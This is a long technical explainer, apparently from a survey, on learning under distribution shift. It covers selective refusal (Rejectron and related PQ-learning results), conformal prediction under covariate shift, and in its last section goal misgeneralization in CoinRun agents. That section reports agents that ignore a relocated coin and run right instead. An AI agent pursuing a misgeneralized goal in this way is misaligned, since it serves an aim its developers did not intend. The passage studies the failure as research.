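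Rejectron assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class of functions, and it uses unlabelled examples from Q to decide which inputs to refuse. It does not estimate either distribution.

### Why refusals are necessary

A classifier that never refuses to answer cannot guarantee low error on an arbitrary test distribution Q. If the training distribution P consists of a single photograph, its label gives no information about how to label other photographs, and Q may contain only those. Even when P is varied, Q may consist mostly of the few inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

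An example with a single measurement shows how unlabelled data help. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a hormone level lies in some unknown interval, and none of the 1,000 patients in the training data has the disease. The interval can't contain any of their levels, so it must lie between two neighbouring levels, below the lowest, or above the highest.

Now 1,000 new patients arrive. A classifier that labels all of them "healthy" could be wrong about everyone in one gap, and nobody knows which gap. If it instead refuses to answer in any gap that contains more than 20 new patients and answers "healthy" everywhere else, it makes at most 20 errors, wherever the interval is. If the new patients resemble the old ones, a gap will rarely contain more than 20 of them, so the classifier will refuse to label only a few.

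Each patient in a crowded gap may look ordinary, because the crowding shows only when the patients are viewed as a group. A classifier that had to decide where to refuse before seeing the new patients could not know which gap would be crowded. It could avoid all errors by refusing in every gap, but then it would refuse almost everyone, including patients from P.

Refusals on Q can have no fixed limit, because if all the new patients fall into one gap, the only safe choice is to refuse all of them. Refusals on P can be limited because the training data show which inputs are common there. This limit also rules out the classifier that always refuses.

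### The definition of PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turn these two requirements into a definition. Let C be a class of functions that each give every input one of two labels, and let f be the correct labelling rule, which belongs to C. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer. Two numbers measure its performance:

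rej_P = Pr_{x∼P}[x is not in S]

err_Q = Pr_{x∼Q}[x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)]

A PQ learner achieves rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any P, any Q and any f in C. The number of examples and the running time must be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The error rate err_Q measures wrong answers as a share of all inputs from Q, including refused ones, so a low err_Q is only weak evidence that an individual answer is correct when the classifier refuses most of Q.

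A PQ learner also doesn't have to be robust. When P and Q do not overlap, it may refuse every input from Q and so give no correct answers there. It guarantees that few inputs receive a wrong answer without a warning, which is closer to uncertainty quantification. A refusal is a crude warning, though, because it doesn't show which diagnoses remain plausible, as a prediction set would.

The definition also doesn't limit errors on P. Goldwasser and colleagues add a limit by mixing fresh unlabelled examples from P into the examples from Q. If half the mixture comes from each, an error rate of at most 1% on the mixture means the error rates on P and Q add up to at most 2%.

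### How Rejectron decides where to refuse

Rejectron first trains h in the ordinary way, by choosing a function in C that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Since f is in C and makes no errors on that data, h makes none either.

It then looks for a rival, which is another function c in C that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the examples from Q. Each rival's score is

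s(c) = (share of Q examples, still answered, on which c and h differ) − Λ · (share of training examples on which they differ)

with Λ = n + 1. A single disagreement on the training data costs (n + 1)/n, more than the score can gain from disagreeing on every example from Q. The best rival therefore never disagrees with h on the training data.

If the best score is above ε, Rejectron refuses all inputs on which h and the rival differ, then looks for another rival. It stops when the best score is ε or less. Suppose a clinic runs it with ε = 5%, using 1,000 photographs from the hospital and 1,000 from its own patients.

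| Round | Clinic photographs still answered | Disagreements with the best rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | Refuse those 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 80 (8%) | Refuse those 80 |
| 3 | 620 | 30 (3%) | Stop |

The classifier answers on a later photograph only if h and both rivals give it the same label.

Ordinary training can find the rivals too. Rejectron builds an artificial dataset that contains each training example n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each remaining example from Q once with the opposite label. The function with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival. Every round except the last refuses more than a fraction ε of the examples from Q, so there are at most 1/ε such rounds.

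### Why both numbers stay low

The limit on errors holds because f is itself a possible rival. It belongs to C and agrees with h on every training example. When Rejectron stops in the third round above, no rival, including f, differs from h on more than 30 of the answered photographs. The classifier therefore makes at most 30 errors on the clinic's 1,000 photographs. Only extending this result to future photographs from Q involves probability.

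Rejectron refuses none of the training examples, because every rival agrees with h on all of them. That alone does not limit refusals on new inputs from P, because if C were flexible enough, rivals could match h on the training data and differ from it almost everywhere else. The VC dimension d measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the functions in C can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two points, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

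Imagine drawing 2n examples from P and splitting them at random into a training set and a fresh set. If a given refusal region contains s of the examples, the chance that all of them land in the fresh set is at most 2⁻ˢ. Functions from C can label 2n examples in at most (2n)ᵈ ways, and h and at most 1/ε rivals determine the refusal region, so the number of possible regions is limited as well. Adding up the chances over all the regions shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of fresh examples refused is at most

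(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

Lowering ε reduces the errors on Q, but it also allows more rivals and so more refusals on P. If we ignore the small last term, the two limits are equal when ε = √(2d · log₂(2n) / n).

### How much data the guarantee needs

For future inputs from P and Q, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, rej_P ≤ ε* and err_Q ≤ 2ε*, where

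ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

The table shows the results for d = 10 (the VC dimension of linear classifiers with nine features) and δ = 0.05. The last column gives a standard limit for a classifier with no training errors when there is no shift and no refusal, (2/n)(d · log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)).

| Examples from each of P and Q | Refusals on P, at most | Errors on Q, at most | Errors with no shift, at most |
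|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28.6% | 57.2% | 3.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 19.9% | 0.36% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.04% |
| 10 million | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0.005% |

With 100,000 examples from each distribution, the guarantee limits refusals on P to about 10% and errors on Q to about 20%. With 10 million, these limits fall to about 1.2% and 2.3%. For a class with a VC dimension of 1 million, limiting refusals on P to 10% would take about 20 billion examples, so the theorem gives no useful limits for large neural networks. These are worst-case limits, and Rejectron may do much better on a particular problem.

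The guarantee is stronger for one fixed batch of test examples. It holds even if an attacker who has seen the training data and h replaces any number of examples with arbitrary inputs before Rejectron chooses where to refuse. With 100,000 examples, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, wrong answers make up at most 5.9% of the batch, and Rejectron refuses at most 5.9% of the examples that the attacker started from. This result covers changes of any size, whereas randomized smoothing covers only small changes to an image. However, the attacker must choose the inputs before the refusal region is set, because an attacker who knows the region can look for an error outside it and repeat that error. Each new batch therefore needs a new run.

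### Refusals on Q

The limit on P also restricts refusals on Q, to the extent that the distributions overlap. Total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q)

This holds because one can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and then, with probability TV(P, Q), replacing it with another. If the classifier refuses the resulting input, then either it would have refused the original or the input was replaced. If rej_P is 1.2% and TV(P, Q) is 0.3, the classifier refuses at most 31.2% of inputs from Q.

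This limit can be far too high. In an example adapted from the paper, a classifier learns which mushrooms are edible from 100 equally common species and is then tested on ten equally common species, one of them new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so with rej_P at 1.2% the formula allows refusals on 92% of Q.

A second result gives a better limit. Among inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P, the refused ones make up at most Λ · rej_P of Q. The nine familiar species are ten times as common as before, so refusals on them make up at most 12% of Q. Even if the classifier refuses every mushroom of the new species, which is another 10% of Q, refusals total at most 22%.

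A clinic can measure the actual rejection rate on Q without knowing these distances, by counting refusals on its own photographs before anyone has diagnosed them. It can't count errors without diagnoses, so the theorem limits the error rate, which is harder to measure.

### Handwritten letters

URejectron, a relative of Rejectron, uses no labels. It looks for pairs of functions that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many inputs from Q, and it refuses to answer where they differ. It therefore works with any separately trained classifier and any number of classes, though it may refuse more than necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version with only one round on handwritten letters. They trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and the system refused the images that looked most like test images.

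The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. On such images, a random forest had an error rate of 3.6% and a small neural network 1.3%. Each of the two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. In the natural test set, the other half were capitals of the same letters. For the adversarial set, the researchers took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel imperceptibly in each.

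The comparison model was SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and refuse at the same time but is trained without any test data.

| SelectiveNet | Images refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate probably describes only the altered copies. It is too high for the whole adversarial set, because half of it was ordinary letters that SelectiveNet almost never got wrong. Either way, SelectiveNet could not detect that the same few mistakes recurred thousands of times.

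The researchers report that the one-round method, with a suitable threshold, kept refusals on P and errors on Q low in both tests. This is limited evidence for Rejectron. The experiment omitted the search for rivals that agree with h, and thousands of near-identical copies are easy to tell from ordinary letters. SelectiveNet also did very well on the capitals, so the natural test doesn't show that access to test data is necessary.

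### What the guarantee costs

Rejectron needs a batch of unlabelled inputs from Q before it can determine which inputs to refuse. A clinic that must answer each patient immediately can still run it at the end of each day and recheck the cases it refuses. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, where flagging a cluster of unusual scans would have been useful even in hindsight.

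They also warn against using refusals as a substitute for representative data. A classifier trained mostly on light-skinned patients might refuse to classify dark-skinned patients far more often, which can itself do harm.

The guarantee assumes that the labelling rule f stays the same, so it excludes concept shift, which unlabelled photographs can't reveal. It covers a change in how common each disease is, provided every photograph has exactly one correct diagnosis. The guarantee treats inputs separately, so an agent whose actions affect what it sees next needs the extension covered in a later section.

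The slow improvement with more data is partly unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and distributions, every learner has an expected rej_P + err_Q of at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled examples from Q. Halving a √(d/n) bound takes four times as many labelled examples. Without a shift, the error can shrink in proportion to d/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

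Their proof uses a P that is uniform over 8n inputs. With n = 100,000 and d = 10, that is 800,000 inputs. Q is uniform over about 2,828 of them, ten of which are malignant. At least half the time, the training data omit at least half of the 2,828 inputs and at least half of the malignant ones. If the learner refuses all the unseen inputs, it refuses at least 0.18% of P. If it labels them "benign", it is wrong on at least 0.18% of Q, and if it labels them "malignant", it is wrong far more often. These figures are far below the roughly 30% that Rejectron's guarantee allows in total for the same n and d, although the two results agree on how performance scales with data.

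Charging for refusals on Q instead of limiting them on P avoids the square root. Kalai and Kanade, in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a refusal as a fixed loss of α. Their algorithm considers every function in C that fits the training data and chooses refusals to minimise the largest loss that any of them would imply. The expected loss on Q is at most

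α · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

With d = 10, n = 100,000, α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.3, this is 3% + 0.36%, or about 3.4%. Without a shift, only the 0.36% remains. The algorithm doesn't need to know P or Q, but someone has to decide in advance how many refusals are as bad as one error.

### Wrong labels

So far we have assumed that some function in C labels every example correctly. Real diagnoses contain mistakes, and Rejectron's default setting handles them badly because it weights each training example so heavily.

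Goldwasser and colleagues consider two kinds of imperfect labels. In one, each training label is wrong with some probability below one half, which may vary between inputs. The learner can use extra labelled examples to clean the training labels before running Rejectron. But the number of extra examples needed grows with dn², which is 100 billion for d = 10 and n = 100,000.

In the other case, the best function in C has an error of up to η on both P and Q. The researchers prove that no learner can always keep the expected sum of errors on Q and refusals on P below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%. Rejectron can run with a lower Λ, which lets rivals differ from h on some training examples. Its guarantee then allows about 30% errors on Q and 57% refusals on P, even with unlimited data. It also requires the developer to know η. Even a small error rate in the best available classifier therefore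 makes the guarantee weak, which matters for skin photographs, where no simple rule matches every diagnosis.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron also depends on finding the function in C with the fewest errors, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes. The artificial datasets make this search harder because their labels are chosen to contradict h, and often no function in C fits them all.

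In 2023, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proposed an easier task, testable learning with distribution shift. The learner may reject the whole test set instead of single inputs. If it accepts, its error on Q must be at most ε, and it must accept with high probability when P and Q are identical. A clinic where one patient in ten has an unfamiliar disease might therefore get no answers, whereas a PQ learner could refuse only those patients. For this easier task, the researchers found efficient algorithms for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, when P has a convenient form such as a bell curve. The algorithms assume nothing about Q.

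*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that accepting or rejecting whole test sets is not fundamentally easier than PQ learning when P can be any distribution. It shows how to turn any efficient learner for the coarser task into an efficient PQ learner.

If the whole-set learner accepts, the PQ learner uses its classifier and refuses nothing. If the whole-set learner tends to reject, it can distinguish a set of m examples from Q from a set of m examples from P. Replacing the examples from P with examples from Q one at a time lowers the probability of acceptance overall, so at least one of the m replacements must account for at least 1/m of the total fall. Holding the other examples fixed at that point gives a test that can identify whether a single input came from P or Q slightly better than chance.

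The algorithm combines many such weak tests to divide the inputs into three kinds of region. It uses the whole-set learner's classifier where that learner accepts, and refuses to answer where nearly all inputs come from Q. It can give every input the same label where nearly all come from P, because so few inputs from Q fall there that mislabeling them adds little to the error on Q. Using a single label is allowed only because PQ learning doesn't limit errors on P.

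The equivalence also means that hardness results carry over. Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of conjunctions, such as "asymmetric and dark and growing", is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas, which join several conjunctions with "or". Researchers have searched for decades without finding an efficient way to learn DNF formulas. Klivans and colleagues show that learning halfspaces with whole-set rejection faces the same obstacle, even when all inputs lie well away from the boundary. This is strong evidence of difficulty but not proof, because nobody has proved that DNF formulas can't be learned efficiently.

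They also showed that this obstacle can be avoided for halfspaces. Efficient PQ learning is possible for any P and Q if, before seeing the test set, the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels. The learner uses the answers to estimate the boundary closely, and labels only inputs far enough from the estimated boundary that a small error in the estimate cannot change their labels. It then transforms the remaining training inputs so that many of them lie far from the boundary, and repeats the process until few are left.

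### Iterative Chow Filtering

The other way to avoid the obstacle is to restrict the training distribution P. In 2024, Goel and colleagues found the first efficient PQ learners of this kind. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to more classes and made it much faster for several of them.

The method requires that two polynomials exist for each labelling rule f, one that never goes above f and one that never goes below it, with a small average gap between them under P. It also requires that polynomials rarely take extreme values under P. The learner doesn't have to find the two polynomials, because a filter that works for all simple polynomials also works for these.

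The learner first fits a classifier to the labelled data. It then searches for a simple polynomial whose average over the test inputs that receive a particular label is much higher than expected from the training data. For example, patients labelled "malignant" might have far more extreme ages at the clinic than at the hospital. The learner then refuses to answer for patients with that label whose ages are beyond some cut-off, and repeats these steps until no polynomial shows a large excess.

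The learner chooses each cut-off so that the refused group's share of the test inputs is at least R times its share of P. The refused groups' shares of the test inputs add up to at most 100%, so their shares of P add up to at most about 1/R. With R = 10, the learner refuses at most about 10% of P.

The filter compares ratios because Q may be a harmless part of P. Suppose P is uniform between −1 and 1 and Q is uniform between 0 and 1. Every input from Q is familiar, but Q's averages differ from P's. A filter that required equal averages would refuse familiar inputs, while one that allows Q's averages to be up to R times P's can accept them all.

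The new method is much faster for DNF formulas when all combinations of the d yes-or-no features are equally likely under P. For a formula of size s, the best earlier running time was d raised to roughly the power √s. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduce the exponent to a multiple of (log s)², which is close to what learning without a shift requires.

The guarantee is also better when no function in C is perfect. If the learner may refuse a share η of P, its error on Q is at most

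λ_test + (1/η)(λ_train + the lowest training error in C) + ε

where λ_train and λ_test are the errors on P and Q of the function in C with the lowest total. If all three errors are 1% and η is 14%, the limit is about 15% plus ε. For labels of the same quality, Rejectron's guarantee allows about 30% errors and 57% refusals.

Rejectron's guarantee holds for every P, while the filter's guarantee depends on the form of P. Some combinations of patients' answers to a questionnaire are more common than others, and nobody has a simple formula for the distribution of skin photographs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave open whether efficient PQ learning needs the pairs of polynomials their method uses.

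## Conformal prediction: sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate

Where Rejectron would abstain, a prediction set lists the diagnoses that are still plausible. It might contain only "benign mole" for one photograph, and both "benign mole" and "melanoma" for a harder one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label.

The computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues began to develop conformal prediction in the 1990s. The method builds prediction sets around any trained model and guarantees their average coverage on inputs from P. The guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy or the form of P.

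### Choosing the threshold

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training. Suppose a hospital has 99 such examples and wants its prediction sets to miss the true diagnosis at most 10% of the time.

1. Give each of the 99 photographs a score that is high when the model fits the true diagnosis badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to that diagnosis.
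2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where α is the error target, n is the number of calibration examples and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new photograph, compute the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were true. Output every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a photograph 70% for a benign mole, 20% for melanoma and 10% for a wart, the set is {benign mole, melanoma}. If the probabilities are instead 97%, 2% and 1%, the set is {benign mole}.

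The guarantee requires the 99 calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from P are exchangeable. If the examples are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new patient's score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores, so the set contains the true diagnosis with 90% probability.

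*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that, without ties, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% here. Ties can only raise coverage. The added 1 in the threshold formula accounts for the new patient. With 100 calibration examples, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the threshold is the 91st. With fewer than nine examples, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and the set must contain every diagnosis.

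The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, and an unlucky set gives lower coverage. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) uses the binomial distribution to derive a lower bound on coverage. With 95% confidence, coverage on P is at least about 85% when the threshold comes from 99 examples, and at least 89.5% when it comes from 10,000.

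### Valid sets from a useless model

A set of all possible labels always contains the true one, so high coverage does not require an accurate model. Suppose a model assigns random scores to ten diagnoses, and the threshold is set for 90% coverage. Each diagnosis, right or wrong, then has about a 90% chance of falling below the threshold and being included in the set. Coverage is 90%, but the average set contains about nine of the ten diagnoses. An accurate model might reach the same coverage with one or two.

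Set size therefore shows how useful a model is, although small sets with high coverage are not always useful. The base-rate forecaster, which gives every patient a 5% probability of cancer, would usually produce the set {benign} for everyone. Those sets contain the true label for 95% of patients but miss every cancer.

### Average coverage and coverage for each kind of patient

Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients have lesions on the body and 10% have lesions under a nail, where photographs are harder to read. A single threshold might give these results:

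| | Coverage | Share of patients at the hospital | Share at a nail clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body lesions | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Nail lesions | 45% | 10% | 50% |
| All patients | | 90% covered | 70% covered |

The guarantee holds at the hospital, since 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, even though more than half the nail patients get a set without their diagnosis. At the nail clinic, coverage falls to 70%, although the model, the threshold and the coverage within each group are unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure in general, as well as the opposite one, where easy cases become more common and the sets include the correct label more often than the guarantee requires.

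Conditional coverage would prevent this because it requires at least 90% coverage at each individual input. Average coverage would then be at least 90% under any covariate shift that introduces no inputs outside P.

Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every P. An exact photograph x has almost no chance of appearing in the data, and neither does any image from a small enough region around it. A second distribution could be identical to P except that every image in that region shows a wart. The data would almost certainly look the same under both distributions, so a method whose guarantee holds for both must include "wart" in the set for x at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis, so with ten diagnoses the expected size of the set is at least nine.

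A computer that ignores the photograph does just as well if it randomly outputs all ten diagnoses with a probability of 90% and an empty set otherwise. Its conditional coverage is 90% for every photograph, and its sets contain nine diagnoses on average. For models that predict a number, the set is an interval, and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) shows that guaranteeing conditional coverage would make it infinitely long.

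These results do not apply to inputs that recur, such as a particular combination of answers to a short questionnaire. For such inputs, the hospital can calibrate on earlier patients who gave the same answers.

### What group-wise guarantees can offer

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A single threshold set for 99% coverage meets this requirement. Errors then affect at most 1% of all patients, so even if they all fall in one such subgroup, its error rate is at most 10%.

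Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) prove in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that meets the demand produces intervals at least as long, on average, as the shortest ones obtainable by this approach or by a variant that sometimes outputs an empty set. If a model's errors follow a bell curve of constant width, a 99% interval is 57% longer than a 90% one.

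If the hospital chooses the groups in advance, it can compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's own calibration examples, and every group gets the usual guarantee. In the example above, body and nail lesions would each have coverage of at least 90%, so average coverage at the nail clinic would be at least 90% too. This method needs more calibration data. A tenth of 99 calibration examples is about ten nail lesions, so the nail threshold would be the largest score among them, and with two or three fewer lesions it would be infinite.

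When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each patient the highest threshold of any group the patient belongs to. This keeps the intervals close to the best of their kind as long as the collection of groups has a low enough VC dimension, a measure of complexity, for the amount of data.

Vovk's method also allows a separate threshold for each diagnosis. Coverage would then be at least 90% for melanomas and at least 90% for benign moles. This guarantee holds under a prior probability shift, because each diagnosis still looks the same. With the base-rate forecaster, every set would become {benign, malignant}, which correctly shows that the forecaster doesn't distinguish between patients.

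### Weighting the calibration examples

Group-wise thresholds don't help if the mix of patients changes within a group. Tibshirani and colleagues deal with any covariate shift for which someone knows how much more common each input is under Q than under P:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Each calibration example gets a share of the total weight,

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The new input has a share too, w(x) divided by the same total, and the method treats its score as infinite because nobody knows the true label. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares of all scores up to that point add up to at least 90%. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

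Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration examples, 900 of body lesions and 100 of nail lesions. Body lesions fall from 90% of patients to 50% at the nail clinic, so each example gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. Nail lesions rise from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 50/10, or 5. Each group now has a total weight of 500, and the threshold rises until average coverage at the nail clinic is at least 90%. That average could still combine 99% coverage for body lesions with 81% for nail lesions.

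Weighting also makes the threshold less reliable. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 360 here, so the 1,000 examples provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If a new input is 200 times as common under Q as under P, it holds about 200/1,200, or 17%, of the total weight. The 1,000 examples then hold only about 83%, which is less than the required 90%, so the method outputs every label.

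Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aerofoils, using a linear model to predict the sound level from five features. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted the model on a quarter of the data, set the threshold with another quarter and tested on the rest. They then resampled the test data so that low frequencies, among other things, became more common. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered an average of 90.2% of test points before the shift and 82.2% after it. Using the true weights raised coverage on the shifted data to 90.8%.

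In practice, nobody knows the true weights. The researchers estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled inputs from Q. If the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of coming from Q, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Any constant factor cancels out in the shares. Average coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%, whether the classifier was a logistic regression or a random forest.

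This test was favourable because it had only five features and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Even so, the random forest sometimes gave a probability of 100% that an input came from Q, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 1% and 99%. At a clinic that replaces dermatoscopes with smartphones, a good classifier could tell nearly all the old and new photographs apart. Hardly any calibration photographs would then resemble the new ones, so reweighting could not correct for the shift.

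### A limit on lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach and limit how much coverage any shift can cost. Their method also weights the calibration examples, but the user fixes the weights, between 0 and 1, without looking at the data. For example, recent patients might get more weight than earlier ones. Coverage is then at least

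1 − α − Σ_i w̃_i · TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ))

Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new example, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new example and example i swapped. R maps a sequence to its list of scores, TV is the total variation distance, and w̃_i is the weight of example i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. If the examples are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds.

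When the examples are independent, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. For the move from the hospital to the nail clinic, d is 0.4, so this version of the limit is 64 points, compared with an actual loss of 20 points.

The limit is more useful when the user has some idea of how the data change. Suppose a hospital replaced its cameras 300 patients ago and weights its patients by 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on, starting with the most recent. Patients from before the change then have at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the total weight, so they can lower coverage by at most about 5 points, however different their photographs are. The hospital needs correct diagnoses for the 300 recent patients to do this.

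Barber and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets, with a target hit rate of 90%. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every possible answer instead of setting calibration data aside.

| | Electricity flow | Election results |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85.2% | 74.3% |
| Weighted scores | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Weighted scores and weighted model | 89.3% | 84.0% |

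The electricity data recorded flows between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, and the weights favoured recent measurements. Weighting the model's training data as well gave higher coverage than ordinary conformal prediction, with intervals 7% shorter on average. When the researchers shuffled the measurements into a random order, which makes them exchangeable, ordinary conformal prediction had 89.9% coverage.

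The election task was to predict the change in each American county's Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020. The researchers used counties in the Eastern time zone to make predictions for the rest of the country, and gave more weight to counties whose populations had been similar in 2016. The weighting recovered more than half of the lost coverage, but even the best result was 6 points below the target.

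Later work has tightened the limit on coverage loss. Coverage depends only on the share of scores below the threshold, so two distributions can differ greatly and still give similar coverage. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) limits the coverage loss by comparing the cumulative distributions of scores under P and Q, using unlabelled data from Q. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance.

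The table sets out what someone must know about Q to use each method with a target of 90%.

| Method | What one must know about Q | Guaranteed average coverage on Q |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold from P | Q is the same as P | 90% |
| One threshold per group | Only the frequencies of the groups have changed | 90% |
| One threshold per diagnosis | Only the frequencies of the diagnoses have changed | 90% |
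| Weights from Q(x)/P(x) | Only the inputs have changed, and the ratio for each input | 90% |
| Weights fixed in advance | Which labelled examples are most like those from Q | 90% minus a loss that depends on unknown distances |

### Tests on shifted data in 2026

*KMM-CP* (2026) measured how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction can lose, using molecular data split into calibration and test sets first at random and then by chemical structure. The table gives the average gap between target and actual coverage, over targets from 50% to 90%.

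| Dataset | Random split | Split by structure |
|---|---|---|
| AMES (does it cause mutations?) | 1.2 points | 8.4 points |
| HIV (does it block the virus?) | 0.4 points | 18.3 points |
| BBB-Martins (does it enter the brain?) | 3.5 points | 45.8 points |

These gaps count coverage that is too high as well as too low. But the targets average 70%, so 100% coverage at every target would give an average gap of only 30 points. The average gap on the last dataset is larger than that, so the sets must have missed the true label far too often for at least some targets.

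*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied tabular data that changed with the COVID-19 pandemic. With a target of 90%, coverage across the tests ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data from P and from 12% to 100% after the shift. Coverage on P therefore gave little indication of coverage on Q, whereas accuracy on P predicted accuracy on Q under many of the shifts that Miller and colleagues studied.

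The same study tested adaptive conformal inference, which raises or lowers the target after each prediction, depending on whether recent sets contained the true label. This brought average coverage back to the original target, but the sets became much less informative. The method also needs the true labels soon after the predictions, and a clinic waiting for biopsies may not have them.

Without labels from Q, one can calibrate on the model's own guesses. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) does this for images of digits and everyday objects, using partly random labels where the classifier is uncertain. The method reduced the loss of coverage but made the sets larger. Its guarantee depends on how far the images of each class have shifted and on the classifier's loss on P, so it is weaker when the classifier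 is poor, unlike the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction.

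## A game-playing agent that should ask for help

An agent that acts many times in a row has a harder problem than an image classifier, because each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by letting it try actions and reinforcing those that lead to reward.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well this training carries over to new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward comes from getting a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or has taken 1,000 steps.

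### Running past the coin

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested such agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills after the shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

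In every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same place and earn the same reward. The reward is correct, since the agent receives it only for getting the coin, but the training levels contain no information about which goal the developers meant.

The goal "go to the wall" would also fit the training levels. To distinguish it from "run to the right", Langosco and colleagues made it possible to pass through the end wall. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

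The success rate alone can hide this failure. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) still got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a script that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. As with the constant classifier, the score means little without comparison to a policy that ignores the relevant input.

### One step of help at a time

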